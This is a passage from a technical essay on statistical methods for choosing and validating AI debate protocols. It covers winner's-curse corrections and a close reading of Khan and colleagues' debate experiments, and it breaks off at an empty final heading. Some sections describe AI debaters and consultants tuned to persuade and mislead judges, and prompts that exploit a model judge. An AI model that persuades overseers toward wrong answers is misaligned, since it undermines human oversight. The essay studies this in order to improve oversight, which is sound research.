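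A team should test two or three finalists if it wants to find a good protocol for later use, but only one if it wants to show that a protocol beats the baseline. Either design is unlikely to produce a significant result if the true gain is only 1 or 2 points, but with five finalists even an 8-point gain will usually not be significant. If the team picks a winner from several finalists, the winner's human score will also be too high on average, and this bias needs a separate correction.

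Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, combine these aims in a single measure. They want the estimated effect of the chosen treatment to be close to the true effect of the best one. For two treatments, and an estimate free of selection bias, they show that

expected squared error = gap² × chance of choosing the worse treatment + variance of the estimate

where the gap is the true difference between the two treatments.

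Suppose two finalists differ by 2 points and the screening gives no clue which is better. If a team picks one at random and tests it, the possible wrong choice adds 2² × 0.5, or 2, to the mean squared error and the variance adds 7.8, for a total of 9.8. Splitting the same 960 judgements between both finalists reduces the first part to 1.1 but raises the second to about 10.1, even with a perfect correction for selection bias. The total is then 11.2, so testing one finalist is better by this measure. With a gap of 10 points, the possible wrong choice alone would add 50, and testing both would clearly be better. A team that expects only small differences between its finalists should use all its judgements on one of them if it wants an accurate estimate.

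When several finalists share a baseline, comparisons are slightly more precise if the baseline gets more judgements than each finalist, because it takes part in every comparison. With five finalists, the best ratio is about √5 to 1, which gives the baseline 297 judgements and each finalist about 133. This lowers the standard error from 4.8 points with equal groups to 4.5.

### Dropping finalists partway through

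A team can also start with several finalists and concentrate its later judgements on the best one. Medical researchers call this a drop-the-losers design. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes one in the ELEFANT trial, which tests treatments for a form of acute pancreatitis. The trial starts with two experimental treatment groups and a control group. Halfway through, the researchers keep the better experimental treatment and the control, and divide the remaining patients between them.

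The final analysis usually combines the patients from both stages, so it has to allow for the selection. In *A multi-stage drop-the-losers design for multi-arm clinical trials*, Wason, Stallard and colleagues (2016) do this by raising the threshold for the final test until the chance of recommending any treatment is 5% when all of them are only as good as the control. They prove that the chance of recommending a treatment that is no better than the control (the family-wise error rate) is no higher when some treatments are better or worse than the control. Dropping more treatments than planned makes false positives less likely, but keeping more than planned makes them more likely unless the researchers raise the threshold again.

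Suppose a team spends half of its 960 judgements on five finalists and a baseline, with 80 each, then gives the best finalist and the baseline 240 more each. It has two ways to analyse the results:

- It can use only the second-stage judgements, as it would after a pilot. The standard error is 4.0 points, and the test needs no correction.
- It can combine both stages. The standard error falls to 3.4 points, but the difference now has to be about 2.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96.

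If all five finalists truly beat the baseline by 8 points, the combined analysis detects a gain about two thirds of the time, while an analysis of the second stage alone detects one about half the time. Many teams may still prefer the second stage alone because its estimate is unbiased and easy to explain. With either analysis, the chosen finalist's expected human lead in the running example is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 from testing one finalist and 1.9 from testing all five throughout.

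Oversight studies are better suited than medical trials to dropping weaker candidates partway through, because someone who reads a debate gives a verdict the same day. Wason and colleagues worked through a trial of four doses of telmisartan, a drug that may reduce insulin resistance in people with HIV. A design without an interim analysis needed 420 patients. Keeping only the best dose partway through would reduce this by 14% if results were immediate. But patients had to wait 24 weeks for their final measurement, and with four patients joining each week, the delay eliminated the saving.

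Other adaptive designs drop every treatment that falls below a threshold, so the number that continues depends on the results. These designs can stop a study early if no treatment looks promising, but a team can't know in advance how many judgements it will need. *A Multi-Stage Drop-the-Loser Design with Superiority Boundaries* (2026) combines dropping a fixed number of treatments at each stage with stopping boundaries. It controls the error rate for each comparison, not the family-wise error rate, so a team testing five versions of debate would need a further correction.

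Successive halving applies the same idea to the screening stage. It comes from research on best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best of several options with a limited number of trials. The team splits its debates equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the variants after each one. With 8,000 debates, 20 variants would shrink to 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1. Each round has 1,600 debates, so the variants get 80 each in the first round and 800 each in the last. In total, the last two variants get nearly 1,900 debates each, compared with 400 if the debates were split equally among all 20.

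Successive halving may drop the best variant almost at random in the first round when the true spread is only 2 points, because a score from 80 questions has a standard error of 4.8 points. It works better when many variants are clearly bad. Like any extra screening, it doesn't raise ρ.

### Testing a variant the model judge didn't favour

Variants that a team drops may still be informative. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* makes this point about drug doses and adds that the first stage of a drop-the-losers trial may have no statistical power for choosing between them. In protocol screening, a dropped variant can help show whether the model judge's ranking predicts human test results at all.

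To find out whether the screening helped, the team has to compare the winner with an ordinary version of debate, such as one from the middle of the ranking. If the baseline was itself an ordinary variant in the screening, it already provides this comparison. Beating consultancy with human judges isn't enough to show that the screening helped, because every version of debate might beat consultancy by the same amount, including those that scored badly in the screening.

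Otherwise, the team could give 400 judgements each to the winner and the baseline and 160 to a mid-ranked variant. The standard error of the main comparison would rise only from 2.8 to 3.1 points. The difference between the winner and the mid-ranked variant would have a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a large failure, such as a winner that is 15 points worse with people because it exploited the model judge, but not to distinguish the expected lead of 1.3 points from zero.

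A single mid-ranked variant is also an unreliable reference point. Variants with the same screening score differ in their true accuracy with people, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points in the running example, and collecting more judgements on one variant doesn't reduce that spread. With the same 160 judgements, the team can instead test 16 randomly chosen dropped variants, with 10 judgements on each. The average accuracy of 16 variants varies much less than the accuracy of any one of them. Language models write the debates, so running 16 prompts instead of one costs little extra.

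Using the lowest-ranked variants can make the screening look better than it is, because some will probably have broken prompts. Their advantage is that the expected gap between them and the winner is about twice as large.

One study won't be enough to tell whether screening works. With 320 judgements each for the winner and one mid-ranked variant in every study, and a ρ of 0.5 throughout, about 90 studies would give an 80% chance of detecting the winners' average lead. A single team will probably learn little from testing its mid-ranked variant, but the result can go into a shared record for estimating ρ.

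## Estimating the winner's true accuracy

In the running example, the winning variant scored 80.5% with the model judge, which is probably about three points too high. Several statistical methods can correct this figure, but they only estimate the variant's accuracy with the model judge. To find out how accurate human judges are with the winning variant, the team needs to collect verdicts from people.

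### The selective curse, the global curse and regret

The right correction depends on what the team wants to know. Suppose it screens three variants, with these results in per cent:

| Variant | True accuracy | Screening score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 |
| B | 76 | 80 |
| C | 75 | 74 |

B wins. Its score is 4 points above its own true accuracy (the selective winner's curse) and 2 points above that of A, the best variant (the global winner's curse). Choosing B over A costs the team 2 points of real accuracy (the regret). Berman and colleagues link the three quantities with an identity, which holds because B's score cancels out:

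selective − global = (B's score − B's truth) − (B's score − A's truth) = A's truth − B's truth = regret

The same terms cancel whichever variant wins and whichever is best. Regret is never negative, so the selective curse is at least as large as the global one. The two can have opposite signs. If B had scored 77.5%, it would still have won, with a selective curse of 1.5 points and a global curse of −0.5 points.

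A team that plans to use or test B should correct the selective curse. The global curse matters more to a team that will keep searching and wants to know how good the best variant in the batch is. Regret depends only on which variant the team picks, so adjusting the winner's score afterwards can't reduce it.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

Empirical Bayes shrinkage requires only the scores and their standard errors. It multiplies each variant's lead over the average by the reliability R:

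corrected score = average + R × (score − average)

For the winner in the running example, this gives an expected score of 77.5% on new questions. If the true accuracies follow a bell curve and the team knows their spread, the 95% interval runs from 74.7% to 80.4%. The conventional interval, 80.5% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 76.3% to 84.7%. Intervals computed this way contain the winner's true accuracy only about 77% of the time, and about 60% of the time if all 20 variants are equally good.

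Shrinkage can change the variants' ranking only when they were tested on different numbers of questions. Suppose one variant scores 82% on 100 questions and another scores 80% on 1,600. Shrinkage corrects their scores to 76.2% and 78.9%, so the team should choose the second.

The accuracy of shrinkage depends on how well the true spread is estimated. In the running example, plausible values for the spread run from 1.1 to 2.6 points, which would put the winner's corrected score anywhere from 76.1% to 78.2%. With three or four variants, the estimate of the spread is little better than a guess.

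Shrinkage can also underestimate a variant that really is exceptional. Suppose 19 variants have a true accuracy of 75% and one has 83%. If that one gets its expected score of 83%, shrinkage reduces it to about 78.5%, because the formula attributes much of its lead to luck. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) explains that the usual form of shrinkage removes the winner's curse when the true values follow the assumed bell curve, but not in general. In the paper's simulations of selecting American neighbourhoods by estimated economic mobility, shrinkage reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

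### Sample splitting and cross-fitting

Sample splitting uses the question-by-question results. The team divides its 400 questions into two halves, picks the variant that scores best on one half and measures that variant's accuracy on the other. If all the variants were tested on the same questions, they should share the same split. The second half played no part in the choice, so the estimate is unbiased for the chosen variant.

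If we choose the winner using only 200 questions, its expected true lead falls from 2.5 points to 2.0, and the standard error of its accuracy estimate rises from 2.2 points to 3.1.

The team can recover some of the lost precision by cross-fitting, which means repeating the procedure with the halves swapped and averaging the two estimates. But in the running example, the same variant would win on both halves only about one time in eight, so the result is usually an average over two different variants, and the team still has to choose one. If it chooses the variant with the best score on all 400 questions, cross-fitting will underestimate that variant's accuracy by about half a point on average, because choosing on 400 questions tends to yield a more accurate variant than choosing on 200.

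### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates the winner's luck by simulating the screening many times:

1. Draw 400 questions at random from a variant's own results, with replacement, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all. Do this for every variant.
2. Find the variant with the highest score in the simulated data.
3. Record how far its simulated score exceeds its score in the real data.
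4. Repeat a few hundred times, average the excess and subtract it from the real winner's score.

The bootstrap tends to subtract too little. It treats the observed scores as the true accuracies, but the observed scores are more spread out. The leading variants therefore look more clearly separated in the simulation than they are, and luck has less influence on which one wins than it does in reality. In the running example, the bootstrap would subtract about 2.4 points when the actual excess is 3.0. If the variants were identical, it would subtract 2.9 points when the excess is 4.0.

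Modified versions draw smaller samples or treat the leading variants as tied when their scores are close. They work in very large samples, but the team must choose their settings, and Berman and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on these choices. With very small resamples, the method overcorrected and made the winner look worse than it was.

### Allowing for the runner-up

Andrews and colleagues use the runner-up's score instead. If the runner-up scored 79.5%, the winner must have scored at least 79.5%, or it wouldn't have won. Its score therefore comes from a bell curve with everything below 79.5% cut off. Their estimate is the true accuracy μ for which the winner's actual score would be the median of that truncated curve:

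1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ) = ½ × [1 − Φ((r − μ)/σ)]

where x is the winner's score, r is the runner-up's score and σ is the standard error. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing ½ with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval.

The table applies this to a winner with a score of 80.5%, assuming that each variant had its own questions. All figures are percentages.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
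|---|---|---|
| 75.5 | 80.5 | 75.7 to 84.7 |
| 79.5 | 77.9 | 63.0 to 84.4 |
| 80.0 | 74.4 | 45.8 to 83.8 |

The correction almost disappears when the runner-up is far behind, but a close runner-up makes the interval extremely wide. A much worse variant could have won only with a very lucky score, which would probably be just high enough to pass the runner-up. A narrow win is therefore hard to distinguish from extreme luck. In the running example, the expected gap between the winner and the runner-up is only about 1.4 points, so very wide intervals would be common.

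*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a related test, the conditional procedure, that needs only two p-values. It counts the smallest p-value as significant only if the ratio of that p-value to the next smallest is below the significance level. Suppose the team wants to show that the winner's true accuracy is above 75%, and the winner's one-sided p-value is 0.0055. If the runner-up scored 79.5%, its p-value is 0.019 and the ratio is 0.29, which is far from significant. If the runner-up scored 75.5%, the ratio is 0.014, which is significant at the 0.05 level.

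Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid method to limit the width of the intervals. It first uses a small part of the permitted 5% error to construct intervals wide enough to cover every variant's true accuracy at once. It then applies the runner-up correction but considers only values inside the winner's wide interval. With a runner-up at 79.5% and a tenth of the error allotted to the first step, the hybrid interval is 72.6% to 84.5%.

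Andrews and colleagues also corrected the results of a real experiment on matching donations to charity. Their estimates for the best-performing treatment were below the conventional confidence interval, so the choice of method can matter a great deal outside simulations.

### The zoom correction

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, build an interval that allows for every variant that could plausibly have won and largely ignores the rest. Their simpler algorithm finds the lower end as follows:

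1. List all the variants and set the permitted error at 5%.
2. Divide the permitted error by the number of variants on the list. Find the margin r that a single score's error would exceed only that often.
3. Look at the variant furthest behind the winner. If it is more than 4r behind, remove it, deduct a small amount from the permitted error and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop. The lower end is the winner's score minus r.

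The upper end works the same way, except that a variant leaves the list when it is only 2r behind, and the deduction is slightly different. The lower end is more cautious because the winner may have been lucky, and if so, its rivals were closer than they looked.

When all the variants have similar scores, no variant leaves the list and the method is the same as a Bonferroni correction. This usually happens in the running example. With 20 variants, r is 6.5 points, so a variant would have to be 26 points behind the winner to leave the list for the lower end, but the scores usually span only about 11 points. The interval is therefore 74.0% to 87.0%.

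Suppose 15 of the 20 prompts had broken the debates and left the judge guessing, with accuracy about 30 points below the winner's. The algorithm would remove all 15, and r would fall to 5.6 points. If all 19 other variants were about 30 points behind, r would be about 4.4 points, close to the 4.2 points of the conventional interval.

The zoom correction doesn't assume that errors are independent or follow a bell curve, so it still works when variants share questions. It can also list every variant that might truly be the best. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to win rates from Chatbot Arena and found six models that might be the best, compared with nine under a full Bonferroni correction. In the running example, the list would usually include all 20 variants.

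### What a 95% interval promises

The zoom and hybrid intervals contain the winner's true accuracy at least 95% of the time, averaged over all the variants that might have won. They don't guarantee this for each possible winner. A variant that wins only when it is very lucky could have an interval that is nearly always wrong. The runner-up correction without the hybrid step does guarantee this for each possible winner, but only by making the intervals very wide.

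*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a particular drug that won a trial needs the stronger guarantee. The average guarantee may be enough for a claim about the winning treatment, whichever it is. By the same reasoning, a team recommending one particular prompt needs the stronger guarantee.

Their own method makes the choice slightly random. The highest-scoring variant is the most likely to win, but close rivals have some chance. In the running example, a team could agree to give up at most 0.7 points of screening score on average. A variant half a point behind the leader would then win about an eighth as often. Because a narrow lead no longer decides the winner, the intervals are much shorter. In their first simulation, intervals from the runner-up method were about six times as long. The method changes how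 the winner is picked, so the team has to adopt it beforehand.

### Which method to use

The table compares the methods for a winner that scored 80.5% and a runner-up that scored 79.5%. All figures are accuracy with the model judge, in percent.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.5 | 76.3 to 84.7 |
| Shrinkage | 77.5 | 74.7 to 80.4 |
| Runner-up correction | 77.9 | 63.0 to 84.4 |
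| Hybrid | 77.9 | 72.6 to 84.5 |
| Zoom correction | none | 74.0 to 87.0 |

Shrinkage gives the shortest interval because it relies on the strongest assumptions. It treats the spread between variants as known, although the team estimated it from only 20 scores.

Berman and colleagues compared most of these approaches in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were similar, and the uncorrected score had the least when they were far apart. For mean squared error, which penalises both bias and noise, the best method depended on the sample size and the difference between the treatments. Choosing by the uncorrected scores always gave the lowest regret, because it used all the data.

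Differences in accuracy can be measured in units of the standard deviation of a single outcome, with 0.8 counting as large. Accuracies of 75% and 77% are only about 0.05 apart on that scale, so most comparisons between protocol variants would count as near-ties. In simulations based on a commercial website-testing platform, where differences were also this small, cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few versions. Shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number of versions rose towards ten.

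For a screening stage with 20 or more variants, shrinkage seems the best starting point. The team has enough variants to estimate the spread and can still use every question to choose the winner. Someone who doubts the bell-curve assumption can also report the zoom interval.

### When human scores decide between finalists

Picking the finalist with the best human score creates a second winner's curse. Suppose the top three variants from the running example each get 240 human judgements. The chosen finalist's true lead over the average variant is about 1.9 points, but its measured lead averages about 3.9 points, an overstatement of 2.0 points. With five finalists and 160 judgements each, the overstatement grows to 3.5 points.

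The size of the bias also depends on which finalist wins. Xu and colleagues give an exact formula for two options. If two finalists have 320 judgements each and are equally good, the winner's score is 1.4 points too high on average. If one is really 4 points better, the winner's score is on average 0.4 points too high when the better finalist wins and 2.8 points too high when the worse one does, because the worse one needs much more luck to win. The formula requires the true gap between the finalists, which the team doesn't know.

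Using only fresh judgements of the chosen finalist avoids the winner's curse but wastes the earlier data. Cohen and Sackrowitz proposed a solution in 1989 for cases where several candidates compete in one round and only the best continues to another. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in the normal setting with unknown variances* (Robertson and Glimm, 2018) builds on their solution.

Let Z be the chosen finalist's average over both rounds, weighted by precision. Z is too high on average, while the second-round score is unbiased but noisy. Many combinations of first-round and second-round scores could have produced the same Z. The solution takes all the combinations in which the finalist would still have beaten the first-round runner-up, and averages their second-round scores. That average is unbiased, because the second-round score is, and it is less noisy, because it uses both rounds. When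 the standard errors are known, the result is

estimate = Z − s₂²/√(s₁² + s₂²) × φ(b)/Φ(b), with b = (Z − r) × √(s₁² + s₂²)/s₁²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two rounds and r is now the runner-up's first-round score.

Suppose each finalist gets 80 judgements and the best gets 240 more. The winner scores 85% in the first round and 77.5% in the second, so its pooled score, Z, is 79.4%. If the runner-up scored 82.5% in the first round, the estimate is about 77.5%, almost the same as the winner's second-round score. If the runner-up scored 77.5%, the winner needed less luck to win, and the estimate rises to 78.6%.

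The baseline always continues to the second round, so it needs no such correction. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* makes the same point about control groups in medicine. The calculation is more complicated if a team drops finalists over several rounds. Bowden and Glimm (2013) derive unbiased and nearly unbiased estimates for that case in *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean*.

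### Can the screening scores count as a first round?

The formula requires both rounds to measure the same accuracy, so the 400 model-judge verdicts from the screening stage can't serve as the first round with the human test as the second. Suppose people average 83% across the variants, eight points more than the model judge. With ρ at 0.5, the winner's expected accuracy with people is about 84.3%, but its screening score is 80.5%. Pooling 400 verdicts of each kind gives about 82.4%, nearly two points too low.

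Screening scores can still help predict the human result if the team has an estimate of the judge correlation ρ. In the running example, with ρ at 0.5, the winner's predicted lead over the average variant in human tests is 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Suppose a human test then measures a lead of 6 points with a standard error of 3. Weighting the prediction and the measurement by their precision gives an estimate of 2.6 points. The estimate would be 1.8 points if ρ were 0, and 3.0 points if ρ were 0.8. The team needs human scores on other variants to choose between these estimates.

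### Prediction-powered inference

Model verdicts can also make a human estimate more precise when people and the model judge read the same debates. Prediction-powered inference does this with a small set of debates that both have judged and a large set that only the model has judged:

estimate = human accuracy on the small set − λ × (model accuracy on the small set − model accuracy on the large set)

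Suppose people are right on 82% of 400 new debates, and the model judge is right on 79% of them. On 4,000 other debates from the same protocol, the judge is right on 77.5%. The 400 debates were probably a little easier than usual, so the human figure should come down. With λ at 0.4, the estimate is 82 − 0.4 × 1.5, or 81.4%.

If both sets are random samples of debates from the same protocol, the bracket averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model judge is badly biased. A poor judge adds little precision. Without human verdicts, the first term is missing and the estimate can't be computed.

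The gain in precision depends on how strongly the model's correctness correlates with people's across debates. If the correlation is 0.5, a well-chosen λ gives the 400 human verdicts the precision of about 520. The agreement that Rahman and colleagues observed between people and GPT-4o implies a correlation of only about 0.24, which would give the 400 verdicts the precision of about 420. At that level of agreement, the simplest version of the method, which sets λ to 1, would increase the variance by about half even if the large set were unlimited.

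Consultancy is harder to fit into this scheme. A person who questions the consultant produces a different transcript than the model judge does, so the two judge different material.

Prediction-powered inference also does not remove selection bias if the screening debates are reused. Suppose the team saves money by using the winner's 400 screening debates as the large set. The model judge's accuracy on those debates is about 3 points too high, and the variant won partly because of this overestimate. With λ at 0.23, the best value for sets of this size, the overestimate raises the human estimate by about 0.7 points, more than half of the expected human lead of 1.3 points. Using new debates for both sets would prevent this.

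Picking the best of several estimates tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, even when the estimates come from new debates. If five finalists are equally good and each has 400 human verdicts, the highest human score is about 2.2 points too high on average. Adding 4,000 model verdicts per finalist, with a correlation of 0.5 between model and human verdicts, reduces this bias only to about 2.0 points.

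## One study followed from model judges to human judges

Khan and colleagues documented how they tuned debaters with a model judge and then tested them on people. Their 2023 models are long outdated, but the appendices list the matches, the pilot experiments and most of the dates. That is enough to check where luck or the model judge's biases could have affected the results.

### Tuning the debaters with a model judge

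The team wrote its debater and consultant prompts by trial and error, with a language model as the judge. In one comparison, GPT-4-Turbo judged a small tournament between four debater prompts on 291 questions. Giving debaters a scratchpad, where they could plan an argument out of the judge's sight, clearly made them more persuasive. A message repeating the debater's assigned answer helped Claude 2.1 but made less difference to GPT-4-Turbo.

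The team doesn't report how many prompts it tried, so we can't calculate how much luck raised the winning prompt's score. A win rate from 291 questions, with each debater arguing both sides, has a standard error of about 2 points. If all the prompts were equally good, the best of five would look about 2.3 points better than it is, and the best of fifty about 4.5 points better. The team also revised the judge's instructions from time to time, so scores from different weeks may not be comparable.

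Khan and colleagues chose debater prompts by how often debaters won with them, not by judge accuracy, because their debaters tended to concede when defending a wrong answer. In the story about the ship, a debater assigned the letter might admit that the letter arrived too late. The judge would then choose the fuel, and accuracy would rise. But conceding helps the judge only if the model knows the right answer and is willing to reveal it, and people need oversight protocols most when they can't count on either.

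Small changes in wording could have this effect. After the team reworded part of the consultant prompt, concessions affected an extra 3% of questions. If the judge would otherwise have been right on 54% of those questions, the concessions would add about 1.4 points to accuracy. This gain is as large as the expected human lead in the running example, and using more screening questions wouldn't remove it. Win rate is a safer measure because each debater argues both sides, and a debater that concedes loses.

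The main tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of optimisation. Some used best-of-N sampling, and others used critique and refinement, in which a second model criticises a draft argument and the debater rewrites it. Playing every pairing would have taken 190 matches, so the team matched debaters with similar records over four rounds, which took 40. Each match covered the same 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

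The three best debaters were all versions of GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 8, 16 or 32 candidate arguments per turn. None of them won more than 51% of its debates against either of the others, so their order could easily be luck. The best-of-32 version ranked first with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but best-of-16 ranked first in the combined ranking from three model judges. The team used best-of-16 in its human test.

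The team measured accuracy by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 questions not used in the tournament, so luck with the tournament questions couldn't inflate the accuracy figures. Debaters that won more often in the tournament also led the judge to the right answer more often.

### Seven pilots and a final test

The team recruited 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how well they agreed with each other and how clearly they explained their verdicts. It used these criteria because supervisors of advanced AI systems wouldn't have an answer key for measuring accuracy. Ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so the selection probably raised human accuracy with every protocol.

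Seven small experiments came before the final test, partly to check whether debaters that had looked promising with model judges also did well with human judges. Each protocol had static versions, in which people read a finished transcript, and interactive versions, in which they could comment or ask questions between rounds.

| Start date (2023) | Questions | Judgements | What the team tried |
|---|---|---|---|
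| 9 November | 32 | 567 | An earlier GPT-4 model, with no best-of-N or critiques |
| 15 November | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 |
| 16 November | 16 | 170 | A prompt encouraging debaters to clash more |
| 24 November | 16 | 336 | Critique and refinement, in debates only |
| 30 November | 32 | 578 | Short and long arguments |
| 7 December | 16 | 318 | Twice as many words per turn for consultants as for debaters |
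| 12 December | 16 | 241 | Interactive protocols with optimised models |
| 20 December | 47 | 953 | Final test, with best-of-16 for debaters and consultants |

The experiment of 7 December checked whether debate had been winning only because two debaters write more text than one consultant. The final test also adjusted for this difference in length, and compared static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. This table shows the percentage of correct answers by human judges and by GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

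| What the judge saw | People | Model judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 | 24 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 | 12 |

With human judges, debate beat consultancy in both the static versions (p = 0.001) and the interactive ones (p = 0.048). Both results remain significant under Holm's method with two tests, but the interactive result would fail a Bonferroni correction, which requires p < 0.025.

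The second result is also fragile because about five people judged each question under each protocol. If the published p-values treat those verdicts as independent, a design effect of 1.02 would raise the p-value for the interactive result above 0.05. The p-value for the static result would stay below 0.05 with a design effect of up to 2.8.

### Did the gain shrink?

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over unaided guessing for both the model judge and people. Consultancy raised it by 6 points for the model and 18 for people, so debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with the model and only 10 with people. This looks like the shrinkage that earlier calculations predict, but the lead was smaller because people gained more from consultancy than the model did.

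The change in the lead is also imprecise. The model judge was scored on the same 47 questions as the human judges, so the 22-point lead has a standard error of roughly 8 points. The 12-point drop from 22 to 10 is less than one and a half standard errors. The change is much smaller when measured by relative reduction in errors, since debate cut the error rate by 48% for the model judge and by 45% for people.

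The team ran the model judge on these questions in January 2024, after the human test had begun, so the 76% is not the highest of many screening scores. The paper gives no pair of screening and human scores for the winning debater that would show how much of the debater's lead was luck.

Seven of the eight human experiments included static debate, and accuracy with it ranged from 86% to 92%. The 88% in the final test is therefore not a sharp drop from the pilots. The gap between the highest and lowest results was 6 points. Chance alone would have produced a gap of about 7 points if true accuracy had been the same in all seven experiments, assuming that each divided its judgements evenly between protocols.

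The same range gives little evidence that the five weeks of changes before the final test helped people. The first experiment used neither best-of-N sampling nor critiques, yet its result falls within the range. Each experiment used different questions, so differences in difficulty could hide a gain of a few points.

### How independent was the human test?

The final test avoided two of the leaks described earlier. The judges hadn't seen any of the questions or stories before, and the software generated a new transcript for each judge, even when several judges had the same question. A lucky debate from the screening therefore couldn't help the winner again.

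The 21 judges had already given about 112 verdicts each in the pilots, and 16 of them had filled in a feedback form after the fourth pilot. Three quarters of those 16 found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 81% relied mostly on quotations. The team didn't tell judges whether their answers were right during the experiments, which limited how much the judges could learn. Even so, newcomers might do worse, and if practice helps more with one protocol than the other, the gap between the protocols could change.

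Some of the 47 questions may also have been used in the screening. Khan and colleagues drew them from the same two parts of the dataset as the 291 tournament questions and the 400 accuracy questions, and the paper doesn't rule out an overlap. If they drew evenly from all 691, about 20 of the 47 would have appeared in the tournament.

An overlap would probably have had little effect on the main result, because debate and consultancy used the same 47 questions and the best-of-16 debater barely differed from its closest rivals in the tournament.

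The stages also overlapped. The tournament and the accuracy measurements ran from 18 to 29 December, but the human test began on 20 December. The team therefore probably chose best-of-16 at least partly on the basis of earlier, smaller tournaments. Those tournaments were also part of the screening, but the paper gives fewer details about them.

### Why the headline avoids most of the winner's curse

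The human test compared debate with consultancy. It didn't compare the winning debater with the other nineteen. The human judges gave new verdicts, so luck in the screening couldn't inflate the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy. The team had also optimised consultants as well as debaters, choosing the consultants' prompts by win rate and giving them best-of-16 sampling.

Optimising consultants for persuasiveness makes consultancy less accurate. In tests with the model judge, best-of-N sampling helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, so judges made more mistakes. The same optimisation made debate more accurate. The drop in consultancy's accuracy is a real effect of persuasive consultants rather than luck, and it may be what people should expect from a capable adviser with its own agenda. But part of the gap between the protocols may exist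 because optimisation made consultancy, the baseline, more misleading. Debate would have a smaller advantage if the consultant were less persuasive.

A small replication suggests debate's advantage doesn't depend on picking a highly persuasive debater. Fleming repeated the comparison with little computing power and without optimising the models for persuasiveness, and still found debate could be effective.

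### Signs that the winners suited particular models

Some prompt changes that had worked for Claude 2 debaters failed with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, and the team then began testing changes on both "in order to not overfit". The failures show that a prompt's gain can depend on the model used to find it. But these prompts had overfitted to a debater, not to a judge, so we can't infer from the failures whether a prompt chosen by a model judge will work for people.

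Best-of-16 sampling gives more direct evidence about the judge because it works like a small screening stage on each turn. GPT-4-Turbo reads each candidate argument next to a stock reply from the opponent and estimates the probability that the debater's answer is right. The debater then uses the argument that received the highest estimate.

The team used a "preference model" to score the arguments. When they replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model with GPT-4-Base, an earlier model without chat training, accuracy with a GPT-4-Turbo judge fell. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different preferences, so they matched the preference model to the judge. But GPT-4-Base also had a strong position bias, so it may simply have been worse at recognising good arguments. In the human test, people read arguments that GPT-4-Turbo had picked as the most convincing.

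The tournament results show the same pattern. After the tournament, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo had ranked the Claude 2.1 debater with best-of-16 fourth, but the other two judges ranked it seventh and eighth. The paper suggests that this debater ranked lower because GPT-4-Turbo had selected its arguments. In one match, a Claude debater with best-of-4 and critiques won 49% of the debates against one with best-of-8 when GPT-4-Turbo judged, and 56% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

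The GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judges' rankings of all 20 debaters have a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Much of that agreement comes from easy comparisons, such as placing most GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters at the bottom. The correlation is only 0.55 among the ten debaters that GPT-4-Turbo ranked fourth to thirteenth. Since both judges read the same transcripts, even 0.55 may overstate how well they would agree on new debates.

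*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a judge model, then trained debaters to win, and reported more accurate judgements on the same reading dataset. Training can fit debaters to a judge's preferences more closely than picking the best of 16 arguments does, so it is more important to check the result on people.

### Two low-rated debaters

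In January 2024, Khan and colleagues tested two debaters that model judges had rated much lower than the one in the final test. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

The debater in the final test was rated 141. The two new debaters were Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60. By this formula, model judges would prefer the Claude debater to the GPT-3.5 debater 69% of the time.

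People gave 519 judgements on 32 questions. They were less accurate in debates with either of these debaters than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, which fits the lower ratings both received from model judges. But the results for the two were very similar, even though their ratings differed by more than twice as much as those of the Claude debater and the debater in the final test. The paper infers that different things persuade people and language models.

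That inference is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. If the judgements were split evenly between the two debaters and between debate and consultancy, each combination had about 130 judgements. At around 80% accuracy, the difference between the two debaters would then have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a fairly large gap could have gone undetected.

The experiment also measured something different from the ratings, which predict who wins when two different debaters meet. People judged each debater only against a copy of itself. One debater can be more persuasive than another without changing the judges' accuracy much, because its copy argues the other side just as persuasively.

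The 32 questions were a different set from the 47 in the final test, so an unusually hard set could also account for some of the fall in accuracy. It's unclear where the 32 came from. Only 200 questions met the team's criteria for human experiments, and the pilots and final test had used 191 of them, leaving only nine. Either some of the 32 had appeared before or the team relaxed its criteria.

### The missing comparison

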